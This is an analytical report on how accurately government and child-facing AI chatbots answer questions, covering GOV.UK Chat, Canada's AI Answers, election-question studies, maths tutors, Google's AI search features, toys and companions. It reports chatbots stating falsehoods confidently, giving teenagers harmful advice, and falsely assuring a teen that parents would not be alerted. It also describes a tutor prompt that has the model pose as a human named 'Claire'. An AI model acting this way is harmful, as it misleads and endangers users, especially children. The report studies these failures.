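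GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and the government officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gives no figure. People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. If the chatbot is less accurate on these subjects than on others, its accuracy in live use could be below 90% even though the software has not changed.

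### What the 90% includes

Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Answers rated inaccurate often address some parts of the question but not others, so the 10% rated inaccurate include omissions as well as false statements. Unless the assessors missed many errors, the hallucination rate can't be much above 10% of answers, but it could be far lower. For example, it would be 4% if six in ten of the inaccurate answers were only incomplete.

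The chatbot also leaves some questions unanswered. Its answer rate for in-scope questions is 88%, after the team taught it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Combining the two figures gives this result for 100 in-scope questions:

| Result | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answer | 88 × 0.90 | About 79 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answer | 88 × 0.10 | About 9 |
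| No answer | 100 − 88 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same questions. If they do, the 90% must be a share of the answers given, not of all questions, because 88 answers can't include 90 accurate ones. But the accuracy figure combines expert review with automated evaluation, and may come partly from a prepared set of questions. If accuracy on the questions used to measure the 88% were 85%, about 75 people in 100 would get a fully accurate answer and 13 would get a flawed one.

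For a user, the nine flawed answers are worse than the 12 missing ones, which at least don't mislead.

### A test by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the replies:

| Question | Reply | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
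| Does someone with £5,000 in bank interest need to do a tax return? | The amount is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may matter | Comprehensive and useful |
| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay the winter fuel payment? | "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" | Partly correct but potentially misleading |

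The winter fuel reply is hard to classify. The charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner with £33,000 from a pension and £4,000 in rent would have to repay. The question did not mention other income. The chatbot's first sentence ruled out repayment, but further down it suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance. An assessor who marks claims one at a time would fail the first sentence, while one who marks whole answers might pass the reply. LITRG worries that people will read only the first line.

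The reply about the house is a plain factuality error, stated with confidence. One possible cause is the choice of sources. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that GOV.UK Chat draws on general guidance, not the more detailed manuals of the tax authority, HMRC. But the general guidance also covers gifts, so the system may have retrieved the wrong passage or misread the right one.

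LITRG found that the chatbot's accuracy on tax was lower than the official 90%, but it published neither a rate nor the number of questions, and it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. A small sample could produce such a result by chance. With 20 questions and a true failure rate of 10%, a tester would find four or more bad answers about 13% of the time. Both findings could also be right if the chatbot is less accurate on tax than on other topics. For example, if tax made up a fifth of all questions and the chatbot got 80% of those right, it would need to get 92.5% of the rest right to average 90%.

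### General chatbots on British government questions

Many people put the same questions to a general chatbot. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, led the largest test of how well the underlying models answer them, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write questions and expected answers in the style of online forum posts. After cleaning, they had 22,066 question-answer pairs. They tested 11 models without web search, most of them on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

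A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines two shares. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is not an accuracy rate, and subtracting it from 1 does not give a hallucination rate. Suppose that the expected answer contains four facts:

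| Chatbot's answer | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts and four true additions | 4/8 | 4/4 | 0.67 |
| Two of the facts and nothing else | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Three of the facts and one falsehood | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The only answer with a falsehood gets the highest score.

These are the results for five of the models when they received no example answers:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Extra claims per answer | Abstentions |
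|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The scores are probably too high. Haiku's answers contained, on average, 16.6 more claims than the expected answers contained facts. If every supported claim had matched a different fact, an answer with that many extra claims could score 0.87 only if the expected answer had about 57 facts. The expected answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words, which is far too short to hold 57 facts. The judge must have accepted many claims that repeated a fact or went beyond the expected answer. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the pipeline by hand and found that the scores agreed well with human labels, but such a check can miss a general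 tendency to score long answers too high.

The gap between the median and the mean is more informative. ChatGPT 5.2's median score was nearly perfect by this measure, but its mean was much lower. This would happen if about 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest scored about 0.96. A zero could mean a false answer, a correct answer to a different reading of the question, or a software fault, so the 15% isn't a hallucination rate either.

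The Open Data Institute has published some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland. The researchers also gave the models three example answers, which the institute described as forcing them to be more concise. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those scored slightly lower. Haiku, for instance, went from 0.873 to 0.863. The institute reported this as a fall in accuracy, but with a lenient judge, scores could fall without any loss of accuracy, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to match the expected facts.

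These models almost never declined a question, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% unanswered. The difference looks real, because every question put to the models had an answer on GOV.UK, as in-scope questions are supposed to. GOV.UK Chat answers only when it finds suitable guidance, a check that a model working from memory doesn't have.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to test whether their answers changed. Fact checkers and data scientists marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave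 rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

This design is good at finding intermittent errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test will miss the error nine times out of ten, while 70 daily tests will almost certainly find it. But 22 questions are too few to estimate an overall rate, however often the testers repeat them, because one question that a chatbot always gets wrong moves its rate by 4.5 percentage points.

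### Election questions in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is the most useful comparison of general chatbots on public information. It was published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers collected 2,400 answers about American elections from six models with web search switched on. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded questions that assumed a false or misleading claim, and they asked every question in English and Spanish.

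The researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model looked for possible errors in each reply to a voter question, and then seven analysts chose the final labels. The main results come from the 1,800 replies to ordinary questions, half of them in each language:

| Label | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | About 27% |
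| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The study's headline rate of 29% of English answers includes both kinds of failure. The figure closest to a hallucination rate is 12%, split about equally between outdated and otherwise inaccurate answers. In two replies, for example, Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of the November 2026 election as the 4th instead of the 3rd. The "inaccurate" label also covers replies that present a conditional outcome as automatic, so an assessor using these rules might well have marked the winter fuel answer inaccurate.

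Errors often came from recent changes in the law. Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least some replies, which could lead a voter to act too late. When nearly all models make the same error, the cause is probably out-of-date web pages, and switching to another chatbot may not help. Four of the 150 questions produced about 30 of the roughly 270 outdated or inaccurate replies.

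OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models ranged from 61% to 66%. With 150 English answers per model, chance could explain the five-point gap between the top two and the order of the bottom four, but not the gap of at least 18 points between the two groups. Muse Spark's results are less comparable because analysts collected them by hand from Meta's chatbot, while software queried the other five models directly. Those five ran without the instructions and filters of their consumer apps, so voters who use the apps may get different answers.

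The language gap also looks real. Every model did worse in Spanish, on the same questions about the same states. The share of fully accurate answers was 16 points lower in Spanish, with about ten points due to more incomplete answers and six to more outdated or inaccurate ones. The analysts reviewed 25 of the most divergent questions side by side to check that they had applied the labels consistently in both languages. In an earlier study, the news organisations Proof News and Factchequeado found incorrect information in more than half of chatbots' Spanish answers about elections and 43% of their English ones, the Latin Times reported in November 2024. The evidence that English answers have improved, with the rate falling from 43% to 12%, is much weaker because the two studies used different questions and definitions.

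Part of the language gap may arise because models sometimes answer without searching. Only a third of replies without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. But some questions may be both less likely to trigger a search and harder to answer, so forcing a search every time might not close the gap.

The models handled loaded questions much better. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. A language model assigned these labels, and analysts checked 5% of them. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models did well because journalists had already debunked many of the claims, so the result may not hold for a new rumour about a local election. The researchers chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, so the error rates they found for ordinary questions are probably higher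 than the national average.

### Canada's government chatbot trials

The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which runs the Canadian government's main website, tested a chatbot called AI Answers in three public trials. The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and downloads government web pages when someone asks a question, so that it doesn't depend on stored copies.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
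| Period | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful answers | 66% | 80.5% | Not stated |

The accuracy figures suggest slow but uncertain progress. The office gives the size of the expert-checked sample in the first trial as 800 answers in one place and as 13% of the total, about 230, in another. With either number, the rise from 94% to 95% could be due to chance. The third trial used different topics, and its evaluation included 174 automatic gradings, so the rise to 96.7% may not reflect better answers.

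The share of fully correct and useful answers, which the office calls "golden", rose by 14.5 points between the first two trials, too much to be chance even with the smaller sample. The main improvement was therefore among answers that contained no outright error but still fell short, and the accuracy figure barely reflected it. In the third trial, evaluators complained most often that a link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed.

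The AI Answers trials also suggest that a language gap like the one in the election study is avoidable. In the first trial, accuracy was 95% in English and 94% in French, but lower in other languages. The office then improved translation and search. The system now translates a question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. In the second trial, 94 answers in 22 other languages had scores similar to those of answers in English and French. That is only about four answers per language, so a serious problem in one language could easily go unnoticed.

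### A human baseline from Canada's tax helpline

Before chatbots, people who could not find an answer on a government website had to ask a person, so the error rate of human staff is a natural comparison. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) provides one. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's helplines and asked up to five general questions. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each subject. The table gives the share of agents' answers that were accurate:

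| Subject | Auditors' calls, general questions | Real calls, general questions | Real calls about the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Agents gave complete answers even less often. In the auditors' own calls about benefits, 56% of answers were accurate and 33% were complete.

The agency told a parliamentary committee that its own reviews had found 94% accuracy. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) explains that about 80% of its calls concern a caller's own account, and it called the auditors' 167 calls a small sample. The two results are less contradictory than they appear. On individual taxes, combining the auditors' results for real calls in the agency's proportions gives

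0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 84%

which is much closer to 94% than to 17%. The agency's reviewers were also too lenient. They had rated all the business tax calls in one sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and 50% complete.

A chatbot that can't see a caller's account should be compared with agents on general questions, where agents do worst. The right baseline for individual taxes is still unclear. The auditors may have asked harder questions than ordinary callers do, which would make 17% too low. The 50% could be far off in either direction, because it comes from only about ten calls if a fifth of the 51 recordings involved general questions.

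The auditors also put six tax questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools got five right. News reports said Charlie was right "about one-third of the time", but six questions are too few for a precise rate. The 95% interval is 10% to 70% for Charlie and 44% to 97% for the other tools, so the test can't show that the other tools were better. Charlie's failures also don't measure how often language models hallucinate. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as a rule-based chatbot, which means it chose from prepared replies. The agency now offers a generative chatbot, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, so the audit is not evidence about the current service.

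### New York and Alaska

In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, gave answers that would have led them to break the law. For example, it said that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans such discrimination in nearly all cases. The Markup published examples but did not count right and wrong answers, so its report shows that serious errors occurred but not how often.

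Alaska's court system found errors in an assistant it was building for people settling the estate of someone who has died. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the courts had expected the project to take three months but had spent more than a year on it, and the assistant had not yet launched when the errors were found. In testing, it suggested contacting the alumni of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school. The team began with 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers took too long. A short list is reasonable for confirming that known faults have not returned, but it can't establish a low error rate. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample and the assistant answered all of them correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 17%.

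### Comparing the services

As with the clinical notes and news answers, much of the spread between these results comes from what each study counts as a failure. Separating outright errors from incomplete answers makes the studies easier to compare:

| Test | Outright errors | Errors and incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, latest figure | Not published | 10% |
| AI Answers, second trial | 5% | 19.5% |
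| Six models on US elections, English | 12% | 29% |
| Six models on US elections, Spanish | 18% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 on US elections, English | Not stated | 11% |
| Canadian tax agents, auditors' calls about benefits | 44% | At least 67% |

The published figures can't show whether Canada's AI Answers or Britain's GOV.UK Chat is more accurate. The Canadian government reports 95% accuracy and the British government 90%, but the Canadian figure doesn't treat an answer as a failure if it was correct and not fully useful. Counting those answers as failures gives AI Answers about twice GOV.UK Chat's failure rate. That comparison is unfair to AI Answers, because it counts a correct answer with a poor link as a failure, and it is unclear whether British assessors would do the same.

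The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it does not publish the assistants' scores. The claim is plausible, since GOV.UK Chat searches only official guidance and can decline to answer. But GPT-5.5, a general model with web search, had a failure rate of 11% on election questions that the researchers expected to be difficult. The two systems were tested on different questions by different assessors, so it is impossible to say which would do better on British benefits or tax.

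The figures for the Canadian agents are much worse than those for the chatbots. Some of the difference may be real, because an agent has to find the rule while a caller waits, and software can search thousands of pages in seconds. But the comparison is uneven, because the auditors chose the agents' questions and the public chose those for AI Answers. Agents did far better on the general questions that real callers asked. A fair test would put the same few hundred questions to the helpline and the chatbot, and have assessors mark the transcripts without knowing which was which. The Canadian auditors came closest to this, but they asked the chatbots only six questions.

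## Measured rates in services for children and teenagers

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. The best-known tests of the services they use look mainly for harmful content, which is often true. For example, when the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys, all of them told testers where to find things like matches and knives, according to The Week's *Should you worry about ChattyBear?* (2026). Those answers are dangerous because they are probably correct. Tests for harmful content can miss errors that endanger nobody but teach children something false, such as a homework helper dating the start of the French Revolution to 1798 instead of 1789.

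### Two maths tutors

Published error rates for AI tutors range from about 0.1% to about 49%. The low figure comes from a trial on Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi describe it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform opened a chat session and randomly assigned it to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message the model drafted before the pupil saw it.

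LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 2,691 of them unchanged and altered 926. When tutors reviewed the altered messages after the trial, they found five errors, or 0.14% of all drafts, and nothing harmful. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". The five errors also include a stray word in Chinese characters, which was out of place but not false.

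The true rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked the 2,691 approved drafts after the lesson, when a tutor might have been handling several pupils at once. If tutors noticed only one error in ten, LearnLM made about 50 errors, a rate of 1.4%. Rechecking a random sample of 300 approved drafts would narrow this down. If the sample contained no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate among approved drafts below about 1%.

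The measured rate also depends on how assessors define an error. Tutors made about a third of their edits, roughly 311, to improve "factual or contextual clarity". In one of these, the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you" with a question about how many students were in the class. LearnLM's draft was unhelpful but contained nothing false. Counting every edit of this kind as an error would raise the rate to 8.6%, though that definition would be far too harsh.

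The high figure comes from a study at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared students who practised maths without AI, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and with a version designed to protect learning. Most students with the plain chatbot just asked it for the answer. That chatbot was right 51% of the time and often made errors of logic and arithmetic, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

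Students' marks would not have revealed how often the chatbot was wrong. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. The gain on practice problems is compatible with an assistant that is wrong half the time. A student who can solve three problems in ten alone will do better by copying answers that are right half the time.

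Good test results don't establish accuracy either, because pupils can learn from hints that contain some mistakes. Students with the more careful version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone, but neither result is an error rate. The same applies to the finding in a 2024 study by Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari that maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors.

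### Why the tutors' error rates differ

| | LearnLM on Eedi | Plain GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Write a one-line hint or question | Solve the problem |
| Correct answer supplied to the model | Yes | Not by the student, who was asking for it |
| Unit | Drafted message | Answer to a problem |
| Human check before the student sees it | Yes | No |
| Error rate | 0.14% | About 49% |

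The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. Eedi's software gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the right answer and, where known, the misconception behind the mistake, so LearnLM rarely had to solve anything. The GPT-4 chatbot had to work out the answer itself, and any slip in its working could make the answer wrong.

Counting errors per message also makes LearnLM's error rate look lower, because many of its messages were questions such as "–8 – 4 is?", which make no claim and so can't be false. A rate per factual claim would be higher. A rate per session would also be higher, but only slightly, since the trial's main analysis covered 467 sessions with LearnLM and the five errors affected at most about 1% of them.

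The tutors counted errors in the drafts, so their supervision did not directly affect the 0.14%. Pupils saw none of the five errors because a tutor had already corrected each one. A school that used LearnLM without tutors would lose this protection. It also could not count errors unless it recorded and checked the messages in some other way.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 51% is a poor guide to how current models do on school maths. Neither study varied the model, the task and the supervision separately, so their results can't show how much each contributed. A useful follow-up would test one current model on the same problems with and without the worked answers.

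Both studies also cover only maths, where most questions have one right answer. The LearnLM team warns that its results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

Tutoring chatbots can mark correct work as wrong, a mistake that question-and-answer benchmarks don't test. When a writer for KQED answered an algebra problem correctly, Khanmigo, the chatbot of the education non-profit Khan Academy, said the answer was wrong and agreed only after the writer had typed it three times. A less confident pupil might have given up a correct method. Khanmigo might also have given in to a pupil who kept repeating a wrong answer. An evaluator could measure both faults by submitting equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and repeating each one if the chatbot rejects it.

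### Google Search on children's accounts

Many children get AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google puts these answers at the top of its search results. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) is one of the few child-safety assessments with figures for factual accuracy. Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media used accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old to test AI Overview, which puts a summary above the search results, and AI Mode, which is conversational.

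| Test | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| Fully accurate answers about news from the previous few days | About 75% | About 75% |
| False assumptions in a question rejected | About 50% | About 80% |

For the last test, the researchers asked about things that had not happened or that nobody could yet know. One question assumed that the Supreme Court had ruled on the privacy of students' data the previous Thursday. There was no such ruling, but AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. In the election study by de la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, models rejected about 90% of false or misleading claims. The two studies tested different systems. Journalists had also debunked many of the election claims already, which they could not have done for a newly invented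 ruling.

How often AI Overview misleads children depends on how often their questions contain a false assumption, so the 50% is not an estimate of that rate. Suppose AI Overview is wrong on 12% of ordinary questions and 50% of those with a false assumption. It would then be wrong on about 13% of all children's questions if 2% of them contain a false assumption, and about 20% if 20% do. Children may well ask more such questions than adults do, since they know less about the world, but the test could not measure that.

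The samples were also small. The three tests in the table used 280 prompts in total, spread over both features and both accounts. If a third of these contained a false assumption, each feature received about 47, and the margin of error around AI Overview's 50% would be about 14 percentage points. Even so, the 30-point gap between the features is probably real.

For history questions, Common Sense Media rated 92% of answers "adequate" or better, meaning they covered most of the main points and avoided certain serious faults. An adequate answer can still contain a wrong date, so the other 8% is not a hallucination rate. When the researchers repeated a history question in the same words, the answers differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective 43% of the time.

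Google objected that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that it could not reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). The first objection is fair if anyone reads the figures as rates for all searches. The second is weaker because the feature's answers change so frequently that a mistake will often not recur when the prompt is run again. An error that appears in three of ten runs still reaches many children. Publishing the number of runs and errors for each prompt would let both sides check the rate without reproducing any particular answer.

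The two accounts got similar results, which is unsurprising because Google gives everyone under 18 the same search experience. The researchers used only children's accounts, so the test can't show whether adults get more accurate answers.

They also gave AI Mode 180 homework assignments, and it completed all of them. This 100% completion rate measures how readily it does pupils' work, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because completed assignments can contain many wrong answers.

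### OpenAI's tests for under-18s

In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate test results for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for that month's ChatGPT update, scores how well a model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers in six categories: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, and gore. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 0.81 for eating disorders to 0.99 for self-harm.

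None of the six tests measures factual accuracy, so an answer that put the French Revolution in the wrong decade would pass them all. The eating-disorder score is also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails teenagers in everyday use, because OpenAI chose difficult examples and warns against reading the results as frequencies.

The same document reports hallucination tests on three sets of prompts: factual questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. OpenAI doesn't break these results down by age.

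ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched later that month, is a collection of settings, instructions and filters, not a separate model, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains. So a model that makes fewer mistakes for adults will probably make fewer for teenagers too. But the settings can change the measured rate even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Common Sense Media found that messages were about half as long after the launch as before it. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with five claims has a 10% chance. The response-level rate would fall by almost half even though each claim was just as likely to be false.

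OpenAI could fill this gap with little extra work by running its existing hallucination prompts with the teen settings switched on. To learn how often teenagers receive false answers, it would also need prompts from teenagers, because they ask about a different mix of subjects.

### Toys that talk

For Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), researchers tested three toys with built-in chatbots: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. The report says the toys gave factually incorrect answers while sounding confident. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) adds that inaccurate answers were frequent, on subjects including history and science. Neither account gives a rate, so "frequent" could mean one answer in ten or one in two.

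Talking toys have an extra source of error, because software must turn the child's speech into text before the language model can answer. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes a year-long project at Cambridge in which researchers watched children under five play with AI toys and found that the toys can misunderstand them. Suppose a toy mishears 20% of a child's questions and gets all of those wrong, and answers 90% of the rest correctly. It then answers 0.8 × 90% = 72% of questions correctly. A tester who typed the same questions into the underlying model would report 90%, and an adult tester who spoke clearly might get nearly the same result. A manufacturer needs both figures, because a better language model won't fix errors caused by mishearing young children.

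### Companions and health advice

About a third of American teenagers use AI companions for emotional or social support, according to surveys cited in Altiorem's *Fake friend*. The same page summarises a widely reported test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of the advice ChatGPT gives teenagers. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes how researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with concerns about self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse, and wrote 20 prompts for each. In a larger run, software sent prompts directly to the model behind ChatGPT, and the researchers classed 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful.

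The 53% is the share of responses that were harmful, which is different from a hallucination rate. Advice on how to hide an eating disorder from a parent can be harmful because it works, and some false statements, such as one about vitamins, may do no harm. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests if the 1,200 responses came from the same 60 prompts. Each prompt would then have run about 20 times, and the result would depend heavily on which prompts the researchers wrote.

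Other assessments measure whether a chatbot recognises a problem. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people. In the later test of ChatGPT for Teens, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis line, a professional or some other medical resource. ChatGPT suggested such a resource in 77% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 74% after it, and the remaining replies count as omissions rather than false statements.

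The assessments contain some evidence about accuracy. Clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT said in its crisis replies to be sound, but Common Sense Media gives no rate. On one account linked to a parent's, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact their parents, even though OpenAI can alert a linked parent to a conversation about self-harm. A teenager could rely on that assurance when deciding what to reveal.

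Google's features sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that has been disconnected since 2023. This factuality error is serious and easy to measure. A program can extract every helpline number from a large sample of answers and check it against a list that people keep up to date, as with invented software packages. This would measure the error rate per number given, and an operator could run the same check before the user sees the answer.

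None of these results shows how often chatbots give teenagers false answers about health. Testing chatbots on adults' questions would not fully measure this, because some medical advice depends on age. Aspirin is a common painkiller for adults, but doctors advise against it for most children. When testers using accounts registered to minors mentioned drinking, AI Overview gave instructions for taking painkillers after a hangover, and nothing in its replies suggested that they were adjusted for age. An assessor using a reference answer written for adults could mark advice as correct when it is wrong for a 13-year-old. Reference answers therefore need to state the age they apply to, and testers need to give the user's age in some conversations and omit it in others.

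### Whether children notice errors

The Turkish experiment provides indirect evidence that many students don't catch a chatbot's mistakes. PsyPost reports that students copied its wrong answers onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material. Some may have noticed that an answer looked odd and copied it anyway to finish sooner, so the copying doesn't prove that they trusted the chatbot. But students who ask for help because they can't solve a problem will probably struggle to check the solution.

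The pupil who had chosen "Impossible" would probably have noticed a message saying they had chosen "Certain", because they knew what they had clicked. A false rule about negative numbers is much harder to recognise, and it can cause mistakes in every later problem that uses it.

The LearnLM trial can't show whether pupils trust an AI tutor too much. Tutors corrected the known errors before any pupil saw them, and the chat window looked the same whether or not LearnLM had drafted the message. Under the sample instructions that the researchers published, the model must pose as a tutor called Claire and not reveal that it is a bot. Pupils knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but not when.

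Common Sense Media argues that children will struggle to detect Google's errors because right and wrong answers look alike and because judgement is still developing in adolescence. This is plausible, but adults did the testing, so it did not measure what children notice. Researchers at the University of Washington watched eight children play with AI toys in two sessions and draw comics about what might happen next. They warned parents that the toys will give wrong answers, but eight children are too few to estimate how many children would recognise one.

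An experiment could measure how well children spot false answers by giving pupils a mixture of true answers and answers with planted errors, and asking which ones they would use in their homework. A small reward for each error found would help to separate pupils who can't see a mistake from those who don't care. Afterwards the researchers would have to tell the pupils which answers were false.

Suppose the pupils reject 40% of a homework helper's false answers and 20% of its true ones. If 5% of its answers are false, then out of 100 answers they accept 3 false ones and 76 true ones. False answers make up 3.8% of those they accept, hardly better than the original 5%, and they have rejected 19 correct answers. Telling pupils to be more sceptical could make them reject more of both kinds, so a study that counted only the errors they caught would make such lessons look more useful than they are.

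### Finding children's conversations

Sampling real conversations is harder when the users are minors. OpenAI's replay study depended on users' permission. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can decide whether OpenAI may use the teenager's chats to improve its models, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Common Sense Media's privacy reviewers found that the default generally allows training on teenagers' data, as it does for adults. OpenAI may therefore have many teenagers' conversations to sample, but they would underrepresent families who opt out, and those families may use ChatGPT differently.

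Age labels are unreliable as well. Common Sense Media's testers opened several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects like middle school and puberty. In some prompts, they stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen settings. A hallucination rate for teen accounts would therefore leave out teenagers who registered as adults, and their conversations would be counted in the adult rate. Children under 13 aren't allowed to use ChatGPT, so there is no account category for them.

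Outside researchers can avoid these problems by working with a school. In the Eedi trial, the pupils gave their consent, and the platform recorded their year group and every draft. But the trial had only 165 pupils, all working on maths in supervised lessons, and children may ask quite different things at home.

### Childlike questions and simplified answers

Most test questions are clear and complete, but a child might type "why is it 2 and not 3" without saying what "it" is, or misspell the word the search depends on. Adults who imitate children tend to leave out different details than children would, because they know what information the chatbot needs.

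Wording affects how well these systems respond. AI Overview recognised about 71% of explicit statements about suicide but only about half of indirect ones, and one of the explicit statements it missed used slang for a suicide note. That test concerned crisis support, so it doesn't show that slang also makes factual answers worse. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by collecting a few hundred questions from pupils who agree to take part, having teachers rewrite each one in standard English, and putting both versions to the same chatbot. Because both versions of a question have the same correct answer, even a modest number of pairs could reveal a difference.

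Answers for children create a harder problem, because simplifying a true statement can make it false. "You can't take a bigger number from a smaller one" is a workable rule for a six-year-old who has met only whole numbers from zero upwards, but it is false for a 13-year-old learning about negative numbers. A teenager with flu who reads that "antibiotics kill germs" might conclude that antibiotics will help, when they don't work against viruses.

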